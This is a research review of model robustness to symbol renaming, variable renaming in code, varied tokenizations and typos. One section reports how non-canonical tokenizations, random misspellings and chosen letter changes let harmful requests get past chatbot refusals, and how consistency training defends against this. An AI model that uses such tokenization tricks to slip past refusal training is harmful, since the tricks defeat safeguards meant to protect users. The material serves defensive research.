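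The code for "young" is arbitrary, but it is the same in every text, so the rest of the network can learn what it stands for. If we replace "young" with "swan" throughout a text, the model receives the code for "swan" and applies what it has learned about swans. *Reversal Invariance in Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) includes a lemma showing that an ordinary model assigns a renamed text its original probability if we also reorder the rows of the embedding and output tables to match. Bochkov keeps the input codes fixed and trains the output table in the usual way, so neither is reordered to match a renamed text. Fixed codes remove learned similarities between tokens from the input, but each token keeps a permanent identity. Neither set of experiments included noisy input.

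### Is a typo anything like a renaming?

Without an experiment, we can only reason about how lexinvariant training would affect a model's handling of typos. The main difficulty is that renaming never turns two different tokens into the same token, so a lexinvariant model can learn that two tokens are versions of one word only from how the text uses them. To cope with typos, a model has to recognize that "apple" and app / l / le mean the same thing. Training on varied tokenizations, the subject of the next section, teaches this more directly.

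Typos also damage the evidence a lexinvariant model depends on. Suppose that each letter in the two-letter language has a 1% chance of being wrong, and that both models allow for this. Somebody typing ababab gets the fourth letter wrong, so the first five letters are abaaa. For the ordinary model, this is the start of either ababab with one typo or babbbb with five, so it correctly predicts that the last letter should be b. For the lexinvariant model, abaaa could also be the start of babbbb with a and b swapped and no typos. That explanation is 99 times as probable as ababab with one typo, so the model gives the correct letter a probability of about 1%. This calculation uses an invented case, and no one has shown that trained models behave this way.

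The example exaggerates the danger because its texts are short. After several hundred characters of English, a character-level model has worked out nearly all of the key, and one wrong letter should hardly change its estimate. The risk is greater for tokens that occur only once or twice, as most do in a short message when the vocabulary is large. An ordinary model can often rebuild "apple" from its fragments because it has seen them in many other texts, but a fully lexinvariant model receives three random vectors and can't learn from other texts what those fragments usually form.

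Related experiments support part of this reasoning. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to do algebra with symbols whose meaning changed with every sequence. The models developed strategies based on how the symbols related to one another in context, which differed from the strategies earlier work had found in models trained with fixed symbols. A model that depends on those relations should perform worse when noise corrupts them, though this is an inference.

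The partial version is more likely to make a model robust. Most tokens keep their meanings, so the model gets practice at inferring the role of a few strange ones from their neighbours, much as a reader does with an unknown word in "she ate an ___ on the train". If the model learns to rely less on any single word, the training might also weaken attacks that pick a substitute word for its learned effect on the model. But better robustness to random substitutions would not guarantee better robustness to substitutions chosen by an attacker.

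### Logic, where names really are arbitrary

In formal logic, a model should ignore consistent renaming of symbols. "p or not q" has the same structure as "r or not s", and logicians call such formulas alpha-equivalent. In *Interchangeable Token Embeddings for Extendable Vocabulary and Alpha-Equivalence*, Işık, Cinbis and Gol (2025) gave the renameable symbols embeddings with a shared learned part and a random part to tell them apart. Operators such as "or" kept ordinary embeddings. This makes the model partly lexinvariant, with a clear rule for which tokens to randomize.

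To measure consistency, Işık and colleagues rename the symbols of a formula in n different ways, collect the model's answers, and undo the renaming in each answer. If u different answers remain, then

alpha-covariance = 1 − (u − 1) / (n − 1).

A formula that uses all five available symbols has 120 versions. If all the answers agree, the score is 100%. If there are 13 different answers, the score is 1 − 12/119, or about 90%.

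Işık and Li (2026), in *Names Don't Matter*, went further and guaranteed a score of 100%. Their model makes one copy of the formula for each symbol. In the copy for p, p has one fixed vector and all the other symbols share a placeholder. The model processes every copy with the same layers and averages them. Renaming the symbols just reorders the copies, which doesn't affect the average, so only the names in the answer change.

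Both studies tested whether a model would learn a false rule about names. In the rewritten training data, the symbols always first appeared in the same order in the answers. The table gives results on normal test data for two tasks: finding true-or-false values that satisfy a formula, and finding a sequence of events that satisfies a formula about time. The alpha-covariance results are for formulas with five symbols.

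| Model and training data | True/false: correct | True/false: alpha-covariance | Time: correct | Time: alpha-covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, normal data | 95.6% | 76.0% | 98.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary, rewritten data | 41.6% | 10.7% | 34.1% | 40.9% |
| Ordinary, rewritten data with random renaming | 93.9% | 93.2% | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| Partly random embeddings, rewritten data | 93.3% | 93.0% | 95.9% | 98.3% |
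| Parallel copies, rewritten data | 98.0% | 100% | 98.2% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2, no special training | 99.7% | 1.0% | 86.8% | 77.6% |

Weakening the reliance on names restored nearly all the accuracy lost to the false rule. But unstable embeddings were not essential, since randomly renaming the symbols in the training data worked at least as well. The random embeddings had an advantage when formulas contained more symbols than the five in the training data. On formulas with up to ten symbols, they solved 77.7% of the true-or-false problems, and the later model with parallel copies solved 95.1%.

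GPT-5.2's results show that a model can be robust to renaming without being invariant to it. It solved nearly all the true-or-false problems, but almost every renaming led it to a different answer. This is possible because the formulas in these problems often have several correct answers.

Both methods need someone to specify which tokens are interchangeable. Işık and colleagues say that theirs does not carry over directly to ordinary language, where the difference between a water bill and an electricity bill may matter. The parallel copies also require more computation. Going up to ten symbols raised the time per problem only from 3.4 to 5.1 milliseconds, but Işık and Li expect the computation to become prohibitive for programs with hundreds of variables. Their model also can't invent a new variable name, so it can't write most programs.

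### What happens when programmers' names change

Computer code is partly like logic and partly like ordinary language. *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* (2025) gives the example of renaming the variable "sum" to "uoWIfiQc", which leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. But a reader can infer from the name "sum" what the variable is for, and a model that uses this clue is not necessarily making a mistake.

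In *When Names Disappear*, Le, Pham and colleagues (2025) tested four large models on tasks that need names to different degrees. Replacing the names cut GPT-4o's score for summarizing the purpose of Python classes from 87.3 to 58.7. One program was recognizably the game Minesweeper from its names, but when they were replaced, GPT-4o described line by line how the code updated a grid. The names carried information that the task required, so much of that loss is not lexical reliance in the sense used here. Summaries of programs from coding contests, which mostly have very short variable names, changed little.

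The names in a program don't affect its output, but changing them often affected how accurately models predicted that output. On contest programs, replacing names with placeholders such as "var1" lowered Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy from 80.2% to 65.3% and GPT-4o's from 82.9% to 75.5%. DeepSeek V3's accuracy barely changed, from 99.3% to 98.6%. On a smaller set of 37 longer programs, Llama 4 Maverick improved slightly.

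Part of the loss probably reflects memorized answers. Le and colleagues gave the models familiar programs with new inputs and counted how often the models returned the output for the old inputs. On contest programs, Llama 4 Maverick did so nine times with the original names and three times with misleading ones. In such cases, changing the names removed a cue that led to a wrong answer. The loss also depends on the form of the new names. On the longer programs, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 69.3% with names made of look-alike characters, but only to 89.8% with medical terms. The larger drop probably comes more from difficulty telling the names apart than from the loss of their meaning.

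Misleading names in code do more harm than placeholders. Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension*, asked models which of two descriptions matched a program. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly in 99.0% of cases with either the original names or placeholders, but in only 76.1% when the names came from the program that the other description matched. The model could evidently answer from the code alone, yet the false names often misled it. A table of earlier research in *Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (2026) lists a similar 2024 finding for code search and duplicate-code detection.

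The effect has limits. In a control experiment, Shen and colleagues asked for a variable's type, such as a number or a list, when nearby code determined the answer. Renaming the variable changed accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points from the original, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Shen and colleagues also ran what may be the closest thing to a test of the original hypothesis. They fine-tuned small models to summarize code, training on the original programs, programs with placeholder names, or an equal mixture of the two. The scores measure overlap with a human-written summary.

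| Model | Names in training | Test: original names | Test: placeholders | Test: misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 |
| CodeT5 | placeholders | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 |
| CodeT5 | mixture | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | placeholders | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | mixture | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 |

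Training without informative names made the models more resistant to misleading names, which they had not met in training. This partly supports the idea of reducing lexical reliance, but the training also lowered scores on the original programs by between one and two points. Training on the mixture avoided most of that loss but also gave up most of the protection against misleading names. For the larger models, which Shen and colleagues did not retrain, warnings and examples in the prompt narrowed the gap without closing it.

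Another remedy is to give the model better information about a program's structure, so that it relies less on names. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) gave a model a graph of how the program's parts connect. Random names lowered the summary score of a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model by 15.2% when it had only the text, and by 0.3% when it also had the graph.

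All these gains concern names that change consistently. If a programmer defines "total" and later types "totl", the program has a bug that a model reviewing the code ought to notice. The same typo in an email should not affect how a model interprets the message. Training on renamed programs does not teach a model to ignore such typos.

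## Does training on varied tokenizations of the same text help?

Subword regularization varies how the tokenizer splits the training text, so a model sees "apple" sometimes as one token and sometimes as app / le. Because both versions appear in the same contexts, the model can learn that they mean the same thing. It also gets practice with the kind of fragments that typos produce, even though the text is spelled correctly. There is good evidence that this makes models more tolerant of unusual tokenizations, but weaker evidence that it helps with misspellings, which matter more to most users.

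### What ordinary models already tolerate

Models trained only on canonical tokenizations perform fairly well on others. The three instruction-tuned models that Zheng and colleagues tested kept between 73.1% and 93.4% of their performance on random tokenizations, and between 62.0% and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. The models generally did worse when a text was split into more tokens.

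An unusual tokenization sometimes improves a model's accuracy. Llama-3.1's tokenizer groups digits in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 / 000 / 0. When Zheng and colleagues grouped the digits from the right, as 1 / 000 / 000, the model's accuracy at adding and subtracting ten-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Splitting computer code into single characters raised its accuracy at choosing the right description of a program from 68.6% to 82.9%.

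Models' tolerance of unusual tokenizations depends heavily on instruction tuning. Before instruction tuning, models given a question split into single characters produced text such as "I aam glade tio hear". Zheng and colleagues reproduced the improvement by instruction-tuning a small Llama model, then removed parts of the training to see which mattered. Removing the usual markers between the user's request and the answer reduced the share of common English words in the model's output from 79% to 7%.

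They attribute this to models treating an unusual tokenization as a misspelling. Llama-3.1-8B could repeat a word correctly from an unusual tokenization more than 90% of the time, both before and after instruction tuning. But when it had to pick the misspelled word from a pair made up of a real misspelling and a correct word in an unusual tokenization, it did little better than guessing. The untuned model apparently recognizes the words but continues in the careless style that misspellings suggest, while the tuned model has learned to answer fluently however the request is written. If models treat the two alike, training on unusual tokenizations might also help with real misspellings.

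Individual splits vary widely around these averages. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) tried every way of splitting a single token in twenty short sentences, 526 splits in total. They measured how each split changed the probability that OLMo-2-7B, before instruction tuning, gave to a fixed continuation. The median split made the continuation about 10% less probable, and 39% of splits made it more probable. But splitting "river" into riv / er in "The river had carved a deep canyon over" made it about 56 times less probable, and an attacker who can choose the tokenization will look for splits like that.

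### Differences between languages

English is probably a favourable case, because it has a large share of the vocabulary in most tokenizers. *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* covers 27 languages and six tasks. The table gives the average relative drop in accuracy.

| Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
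| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer normally splits into more pieces. Within English, science questions with more fragmented canonical tokenizations were also more likely to be answered incorrectly when the tokenization changed. Most of the loss remained when the random tokenization was within 5% of the canonical one in length, so longer input is not the main reason for the loss, and where the text is split matters independently of length.

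Fragmentation doesn't explain every difference. When the models had to match sentences with their translations, Thai and the major European languages were among the most sensitive, while Chinese, Japanese and Korean were less so. The main comparison also leaves out nine languages, including Bengali and Tamil, because Qwen's tokenizer already splits their text almost into single characters. Random tokenizations of these languages hardly differ from the canonical ones, so a small drop would be weak evidence of the model's tolerance.

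Larger models did somewhat better. From the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 14-billion-parameter one, the relative drop shrank from 14.6% to 10.8% on questions about a passage, and from 21.1% to 16.2% on maths.

### How to vary a tokenization

Byte-pair encoding builds up each word by merging its letters in a fixed order. For "unrelated", it merges r with e, then a with t, and continues until the whole word is one token. *BPE-Dropout* (Provilkov, Emelianenko and Voita, 2019) randomly skips some of these merges. At each step, it drops each available merge with a small probability, usually 0.1, and performs whichever remaining merge comes first in the order. "Unrelated" may then become un / rel / ated or u / n / relate / d. A probability of 0 gives ordinary byte-pair encoding, and a probability of 1 leaves every word as single letters.

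Provilkov and colleagues used this method to train translation systems, then tested them with ordinary tokenization. Quality rose on all twelve translation tasks, by up to 2.3 points of BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with a human translation. The gain shrank as training data grew.

The dropout probability gives poor control over how much the tokenization changes. Steger and colleagues applied the method 50,000 times to a sentence beginning "revolution is a rapid, fundamental transformation". At a probability of 0.1, the method added fewer than one token on average, but sometimes six. At 0.5, it added between 6 and 44.

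*StochasTok* (Sims, Foster and colleagues, 2025) starts from the finished canonical tokenization instead. It picks a token at random, replaces it with two tokens from the vocabulary that spell the same thing, and repeats. By default, it makes one attempt for every ten tokens. The method works with any tokenizer, and because it uses only tokens already in the vocabulary, it can be applied to a model that has already been trained.

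Sims and colleagues used varied tokenizations to teach models how words are spelled, not to make them robust. They pretrained a 50-million-parameter model on varied tokenizations, then fine-tuned it in the ordinary way on questions such as which of four words has the most n's. It soon answered almost perfectly, while a model pretrained only on canonical tokenizations did not. Adding 2,000 steps with varied tokenizations to the end of an ordinary 30,000-step training run had the same effect.

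StochasTok can't reach every valid tokenization, however, because it splits one token into two at a time. Steger and colleagues point out that re / vol / ution is a valid tokenization of "revolution" with the vocabulary they used. To reach it, StochasTok would first have to produce "revol" or "volution", and neither is in the vocabulary.

The program also produces some of its possible tokenizations much more often than others, so the model is hardly ever trained on some of them. Suppose a word has been cut into two pieces, one of which can be split further in only one way and the other in four. If the program picks each piece half the time, the single option has probability 1/2 and each of the other four has probability 1/8.

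Steger and colleagues fixed both problems by sampling every possible tokenization with equal probability. Suppose the vocabulary contains only "swan", "sw", "an" and the four single letters. The word "swan" then has five tokenizations, of which one begins with "swan", two with "sw" and two with "s". A program can produce all five equally often by choosing the first token with probabilities 1/5, 2/5 and 2/5, then counting the tokenizations of the remaining letters and choosing the next token in the same way. For a whole text, it can store the counts for each position instead of listing all the tokenizations.

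The first of their two methods, StochasTok-Uni, decides how many splits each token gets, as StochasTok does, then chooses with equal probability among the ways of making that many splits. The second, Uniform-K, fixes only the total number of splits for the whole text and samples uniformly from every tokenization with that total, including those with tokens that cross the usual boundaries.

### How much robustness does it buy?

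Steger and colleagues repeated their Llama-1b experiment on letter puzzles, this time fine-tuning the model on ten random tokenizations of each of 10,000 puzzles. The table shows the results of testing it on random tokenizations. The second column is the number of splits during training, divided by the number of canonical tokens.

| Fine-tuning | Splits per token | Clean accuracy | Change on random tokenizations |
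|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical | 0 | 94.0% | −29.8 points |
| StochasTok | 0.1 | 94.8% | −11.7 |
| StochasTok | 0.5 | 94.8% | −0.5 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.1 | 94.8% | −8.8 |
| StochasTok-Uni | 0.5 | 93.6% | −0.1 |
| Uniform-K | 0.1 | 93.8% | −4.8 |
| Uniform-K | 0.5 | 96.2% | −0.6 |

With one split for every two tokens, the accuracy loss almost disappears whichever method is used, and clean accuracy hardly changes. Against the worst tokenizations a search program could find, the model trained with Uniform-K was 69.6% accurate, compared with 6.1% after canonical fine-tuning. That is still about 25 points below its clean accuracy.

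Much of the new methods' advantage over StochasTok seems to come from covering more tokenizations rather than from sampling them evenly. Steger and colleagues built a version of StochasTok that could also split a token into three, which let it produce re / vol / ution, but kept the uneven sampling. Models trained with this version resisted the harder attacks better than models trained with the original. Sampling evenly from only the tokenizations the original could produce brought no significant improvement.

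They also proved a limit on how much changing the tokenization can alter the output of a simplified one-layer model. The limit is proportional to the square root of the number of changed tokens, and also depends on the model's weights. This is only limited support for training on varied tokenizations, because the limit holds however the model was trained. The proof also assumes that tokens are replaced at fixed positions, whereas splitting a token moves every later one. Their measurements on Llama-1b are more informative, because they compare the two kinds of training. After varied fine-tuning, the internal vectors for different tokenizations of the same common word were closer together than after canonical fine-tuning, especially in the deeper layers.

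Puzzles about letters probably exaggerate the benefit, since splitting words into smaller pieces directly helps a model with the task. On six broader benchmarks, Steger and colleagues tried a weaker method, putting ten solved examples in the prompt without changing Llama-8b's weights. With canonically tokenized examples, randomly tokenizing the question lowered accuracy by 1.9 to 7.4 points, so there was less to gain than on the letter puzzles. With randomly tokenized examples, the drop was at most 3.2 points, but clean accuracy fell by 6 points on one benchmark.

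*Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* also found only a small benefit when it fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions and tested the model on similar questions in all the languages.

| Training | Canonical | Random tokenization | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.3% | 71.8% | 8.5% |
| 30 identical copies of each question | 81.2% | 73.7% | 9.4% |
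| 30 copies with varied tokenizations | 81.8% | 74.8% | 8.6% |

Varied training helped only slightly, though the paper presents it as an effective remedy. Accuracy on random tokenizations rose by three points, but two of those came from repeating the questions in their usual form. The relative drop in accuracy from usual to random tokenizations was the same after training as before. Varying the tokenization mainly prevented the slight loss of robustness that ordinary fine-tuning caused. The effect may be small partly because the learning rate was forty times lower than the one Steger and colleagues used.

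### Vary the question or the answer?

A language model's training text serves as both context and prediction target. Wolf and colleagues prove in two propositions that varying the tokenization of the context is quite different from varying the tokenization of the target.

The first concerns the text to be predicted. Let X be a text, and let T be a tokenization of it that the trainer draws at random from a distribution q. If P is the probability that the model assigns, the average loss is

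E[−log P(T)] = E[−log P(X)] + E[H(q(·|X))] + E[KL(q(·|X) ‖ P(·|X))].

The first term on the right is the loss for the text itself, regardless of how it is split into tokens. The second is the entropy of the random choice of tokenization, which measures how unpredictable that choice is. The third measures how far the model's distribution over tokenizations differs from the trainer's, and it can't be negative. A better model can reduce the first and third terms, but not the second.

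Suppose the trainer picks at random, with equal probability, among 512 tokenizations of "revolution". Even a model that assigns probability 1 to "revolution" as the next word can't predict which tokenization it will be, so its average loss on that word is at least log₂ 512 = 9 bits. To reach this minimum, the model also has to produce all 512 tokenizations equally often when it generates text.

For the second proposition, the trainer varies only the tokenization of the prompt Z and keeps the answer X in canonical form. The lowest possible average loss is still H(X|Z), the unpredictability of the answer given the text of the prompt, as in ordinary training. This is because the random split depends only on the prompt, so it neither adds nor removes information about the answer. Training on varied prompts therefore specifies how the model should respond to tokenizations that ordinary training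 doesn't cover, without conflicting with the original goal.

Experiments confirm that varying the tokenization of answers has drawbacks. When Steger and colleagues pretrained a small model entirely on varied tokenizations, with one split for every two tokens, its perplexity on canonical text rose from 29.8 to 53.1, and its accuracy on four standard benchmarks fell by between 1.8 and 5 points. Sims and colleagues had reported no loss on such benchmarks, but by default they split tokens one-fifth as often. When Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a model on heavily varied tokenizations of both prompts and answers, between 42% and 92% of the tokens it wrote were non-canonical. When they varied only the prompts, the share stayed below 0.1%.

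Early results in translation hinted at the same thing, with the source sentence corresponding to the prompt and the translation to the answer. When trained on 16 million sentence pairs, Provilkov and colleagues' models scored 34.4 BLEU without varied tokenization, 34.8 with it in the source only, and 33.7 with it on both sides. With only 250,000 pairs, varying both sides worked best, presumably because variety helps more when data is scarce.

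The second proposition describes the best possible model, not what a finite training run will produce. In practice, fine-tuning on varied prompts still damages a model's other abilities.

### Keeping refusals intact

Developers use canonical tokenizations when they train chatbots to refuse harmful requests. The chatbots can fail to refuse the same text when it is tokenized differently. An attacker must control the tokens to exploit this, so a service can prevent it by tokenizing all incoming text itself.

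Wolf and colleagues used consistency training to make refusals robust to changes in tokenization. They start with two identical copies of a model. One stays frozen and receives each prompt in its canonical tokenization, while the other receives the same prompt in different tokenizations and is trained to match the frozen copy's behaviour. Because the frozen copy provides the target, no one has to supply correct answers or label the prompts as harmful.

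In the main version, the frozen copy writes an answer of up to 128 tokens. The copy in training then reads its own version of the prompt followed by that same answer. At every position j in the answer y, the method compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token v:

d(t) = Σⱼ Σᵥ P_frozen(v | canonical prompt, y before j) · log [ P_frozen(v | canonical prompt, y before j) / P_trained(v | prompt as t, y before j) ].

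This disagreement is zero if the two copies agree completely. For each prompt, the method samples eight tokenizations uniformly from all possible ones and keeps the two largest disagreements, d₁ and d₂. The loss is the average (d₀ + d₁ + d₂) / 3, where d₀ is the disagreement on the prompt's canonical tokenization. Including d₀ discourages the model from drifting from its normal behaviour. Keeping only the two largest disagreements saves computation and gave similar robustness to using all eight.

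Two variants change what is compared. One uses only the probability of the token that the frozen copy generated. The other matches the two copies' internal vectors at the end of the prompt, in every layer, without using the answer.

The table shows the results for the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B. "Attack success" is the share of 200 harmful requests, none used in training, that got an unsafe answer when split into tokens in the worst way a search program found for each model. "Safe requests refused" comes from 250 harmless questions that resemble harmful ones. The last three columns give benchmark accuracy for the original model and the change in percentage points for the others.

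| Fine-tuning | Attack success | Safe requests refused | Broad exam questions | School maths | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0% | 6.5% | 59.7% | 82.3% | 68.2% |
| Own answers, canonical prompts only | 32.5% | 10.2% | −2.0 | −4.2 | −6.7 |
| StochasTok in prompts and answers | 20.5% | 10.8% | −9.4 | −17.3 | −17.6 |
| Supplied answers, varied prompts | 2.0% | 23.5% | −5.8 | −12.8 | −18.5 |
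| Consistency, all probabilities | 2.0% | 6.8% | −3.9 | −3.3 | −4.6 |
| Consistency, written token only | 3.0% | 8.5% | −0.6 | −6.4 | −5.9 |
| Consistency, internal vectors | 3.8% | 6.4% | −4.2 | −4.7 | −12.4 |

All four methods that deeply varied the prompts' tokenization reduced attack success to a few percent. The differences among them are too small to rank them, since repeated runs of the same method varied as much. Consistency training lowered benchmark scores less than training on supplied answers did. Fine-tuning a model on its own answers to canonical prompts lowered scores about as much as consistency training on two of the three benchmarks, so part of the loss doesn't come from the varied tokenizations.

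The 23.5% refusal rate for supplied answers is not very reliable, since two further runs gave 9.2% and 11.0%. The attack figures also depend on an automatic judge, which labelled some harmless answers as unsafe. A second judge gave lower rates throughout, but every fine-tuned model's rate was still below the original model's.

### What consistency training needs

The tokenizations have to differ a lot from the standard one. When Wolf and colleagues sampled evenly from all tokenizations, prompts became 3.6 times as long on average, and 2.0% of attacks succeeded. When they used StochasTok's milder splits, which made prompts 1.3 times as long, 16.5% succeeded. This fits the result on letter puzzles, where training on a wider range of tokenizations gave better protection in the worst case.

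The training prompts also have to mix harmful and harmless requests. When the model was trained on harmless prompts alone, attacks still succeeded 31.5% of the time, even though its internal vectors for different tokenizations of a harmful request had moved much closer together. General tolerance of unusual tokenizations evidently doesn't guarantee that a particular behaviour will persist under them. But a model trained only on harmful requests refused 46.5% of ordinary harmless instructions. In the main experiments, about 28% of the prompts were harmful.

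More tokenizations can't replace more prompts, at least when the method compares probabilities. Training Llama-3.2-3B on the full set of prompts gave an attack success rate of 2.2% when answers were sampled at random, and training on an eighth of the prompts gave 6.0%. Drawing eight times as many tokenizations of each remaining prompt raised the rate to 20.6% and lowered accuracy on school maths by a further 10 points. A variant of the method that matched internal vectors along the answer as well as at the end of the prompt was much less sensitive to the number of prompts.

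To see why refusals fail, Wolf and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using OLMo-2-7B's internal vectors for canonical prompts. It recognized all the harmful requests in canonical form, 60% in random tokenizations and 32% in the worst tokenizations the attack found. A second classifier, which identified the topic of a request, did no worse on the attack's tokenizations than on random ones with the same number of splits. The attack therefore seems to hide what would trigger a refusal while leaving the topic fairly easy to identify. After the model was given consistency training, the first classifier recognized 92% of the attacked requests without any adjustment.

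The same approach lowered attack success on two smaller models, but with greater side effects. On Gemma-3-4B, the variant that compared probabilities lowered scores by 10 points on broad exam questions and 23 on following instructions. The variant that matched internal vectors at the end of the prompt lowered school maths scores by 54 points. On Llama-3.2-3B, comparing probabilities raised the refusal rate for safe requests from 6% to 19%. The variant that also matched vectors along the answer reduced benchmark accuracy least on both models, though it still lowered scores on following instructions by about 13 points. None of these studies of varied training used a model with more than 8 billion parameters, so the side effects on larger models are unknown.

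### Does the tolerance extend to misspellings?

So far only the tokenization of the text has changed. If models do treat unusual tokenizations as misspellings, training on them should also help with typos, and could perhaps replace training on misspelled text.

There is some direct evidence that it helps. Provilkov and colleagues found that translation systems trained with varied tokenizations scored up to 2 BLEU points higher on noisy source text than ordinary ones, even with plenty of training data. With that much data, varied tokenizations barely helped on clean text, so the extra gain on noisy text probably came from better handling of noise.

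Steger and colleagues tested their small pretrained model on TokSuite, which includes several kinds of altered text. Training on varied tokenizations raised accuracy on questions with keyboard errors from 29% to 41%, and on questions with historical spellings from 35% to 50%. But accuracy on contractions fell from 59% to 41%, and on abbreviations from 38% to 27%, so the overall score dropped slightly, from 37.5% to 36.2%. Each category seems to have only about 40 questions, so the improvement on keyboard errors amounts to around five questions. The losses are still plausible, because contractions and abbreviations are familiar forms with their own usual tokens, and a model that has seen those tokens less often may process them less accurately.

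Wolf and colleagues found that consistency training can make refusals robust to misspellings, even when the model saw none in training. Eight random character substitutions in a harmful request raised OLMo-2-7B's rate of unsafe answers from 0% to 19.5%. After consistency training, the rate with these substitutions was 0% when the method compared probabilities and 1% when it matched internal vectors. The model trained only on harmless prompts gave unsafe answers 26.5% of the time, more often than the original model.

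The trained models didn't necessarily understand misspelled text better. When Wolf and colleagues added the same kind of noise to harmless requests, answers changed just as much with consistency training as without it. Only the tendency to refuse harmful requests carried over, and the training had specifically reinforced that.

Protection against deliberate changes to the text was uneven. Wolf and colleagues tested one attack that adds text to a harmful request and another that changes chosen letters in it. The table gives the share of requests that got an unsafe answer.

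| Model | Consistency training | Added text | Chosen letter changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | none | 41.0% | 48.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | all probabilities | 22.5% | 17.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | internal vectors | 17.0% | 36.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | none | 46.5% | 8.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | all probabilities | 73.5% | 3.5% |
| Gemma-3-4B | internal vectors | 24.5% | 15.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | none | 65.5% | 50.0% |
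| OLMo-2-7B | all probabilities | 81.6% | 41.6% |
| OLMo-2-7B | internal vectors | 45.5% | 46.7% |

A model's robustness to noise may be a poor guide to its robustness to attack. Training OLMo-2-7B by comparing probabilities eliminated its unsafe answers under random letter changes, but deliberately chosen letter changes still succeeded 41.6% of the time. The same training made two of the three models more vulnerable to added text.

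Matching internal vectors made attacks that add text less successful on all three models. But on Gemma-3-4B, 41% of the trained model's answers to this attack were gibberish, such as a single repeated token. Wolf and colleagues reasonably don't count gibberish as a successful attack, since it contains nothing harmful, but this means part of the measured protection came from gibberish rather than from the model learning to refuse.

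## Do models that read bytes or characters withstand noise better?

Training on varied tokenizations teaches a model that the single token "apple" and the two tokens "app" and "le" spell the same word. A byte-level model doesn't need this training, because any text has only one sequence of bytes. Its vocabulary consists of the 256 possible bytes and a few special markers, so it has no whole-word tokens for a typo to break up.

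Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "doctor" mistyped as "doctro". GPT-4o's tokenizer encodes the correct spelling as a single token and the typo as two, doct / ro. A byte-level model reads d / o / c / t / o / r for the correct spelling and d / o / c / t / r / o for the typo, so only two of the six bytes change. A wrong letter changes one byte, and an extra letter adds one. These counts are somewhat higher outside plain English text, since an accented letter usually takes two bytes and a Chinese character three.

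The character-reading encoder that Tao and colleagues tested also differed from the ordinary encoders in architecture. A fair test would compare models that differ only in how they split the text.

### Fourteen models with different tokenizers

Altıntaş and colleagues trained fourteen such models, each with about a billion parameters outside its embeddings. The models had the same architecture, read the same documents in the same order, and started with the same embedding for any token their vocabularies shared. The training text was 40% English and 15% each Chinese, Turkish, Italian and Farsi. One model split text into bytes, using the tokenizer of ByT5, an earlier byte-level model.

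Each model was trained on about 100 billion tokens. The ByT5 model reads bytes, which are much smaller than ordinary tokens, so it was trained on only 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Llama-3.2's tokenizer was trained on 452. When the researchers retrained four of the models on identical text, their robustness hardly changed. ByT5 was not one of the four, so its results may partly reflect having less training text.

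The test has about 5,000 multiple-choice questions. Most are altered versions of 40 simple ones, such as "The capital of Japan is", and native speakers of each language prepared the alterations. The table gives clean accuracy and the relative drop for five of the tokenizers.

| Tokenizer | Clean accuracy | English spelling and grammar | English noise | Noise in other languages | Average drop, all changes |
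|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TokenMonster | 76% | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ByT5 (bytes) | 80% | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Comma | 84% | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| Llama-3.2 | 87% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Average of all 14 | 84% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.24 |

ByT5's average drop is only slightly smaller than the overall average, and three ordinary tokenizers do as well as ByT5. Its clearest lead is on English spelling and grammar mistakes. One such mistake, writing "weak" for "week" in a question about the number of days in a week, made six of the fourteen models answer wrongly.

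ByT5's lead nearly disappears on English noise. It did slightly worse than average on wrong neighbouring keys, scanning errors, missing spaces and general typos, and better only on deleted characters. These differences are small enough to be chance, since each type of noise has few questions, but they show no sign of the large advantage that the "doctro" example might suggest.

The benefit was greater in some other languages. ByT5 lost 0.13 on Turkish text with wrong-key typos, compared with an average of 0.24, and 0.11 on Chinese text with scanning errors, compared with 0.24. Ordinary tokenizers split Turkish words less predictably. When someone types "gün sayısı" (number of days) with the space one letter too late, Llama-3.2's tokenizer splits it into gü / ns / ay / ısı instead of gün / sayısı. A byte-level model reads the same bytes with two swapped.

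Relative drops also overstate ByT5's advantage, because it started from a lower clean accuracy. On the unaltered English questions, it scored 90% and the Llama-3.2 model scored 100%. English spelling errors alone reduced those scores by a relative 6% and 14%, to roughly 85% for both. The byte-level model lost less but did not end up more accurate. It might have been more accurate if trained on as much text as the Llama-3.2 model, but that would have required more than four times as many training tokens.

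Reading bytes does little to help a model handle changes of wording. "Youthful" shares only its first three letters with "young", so replacing one with the other changes most of the bytes. When similar words replaced the original ones in the English questions, ByT5's performance dropped by 0.08, compared with an average drop of 0.07.

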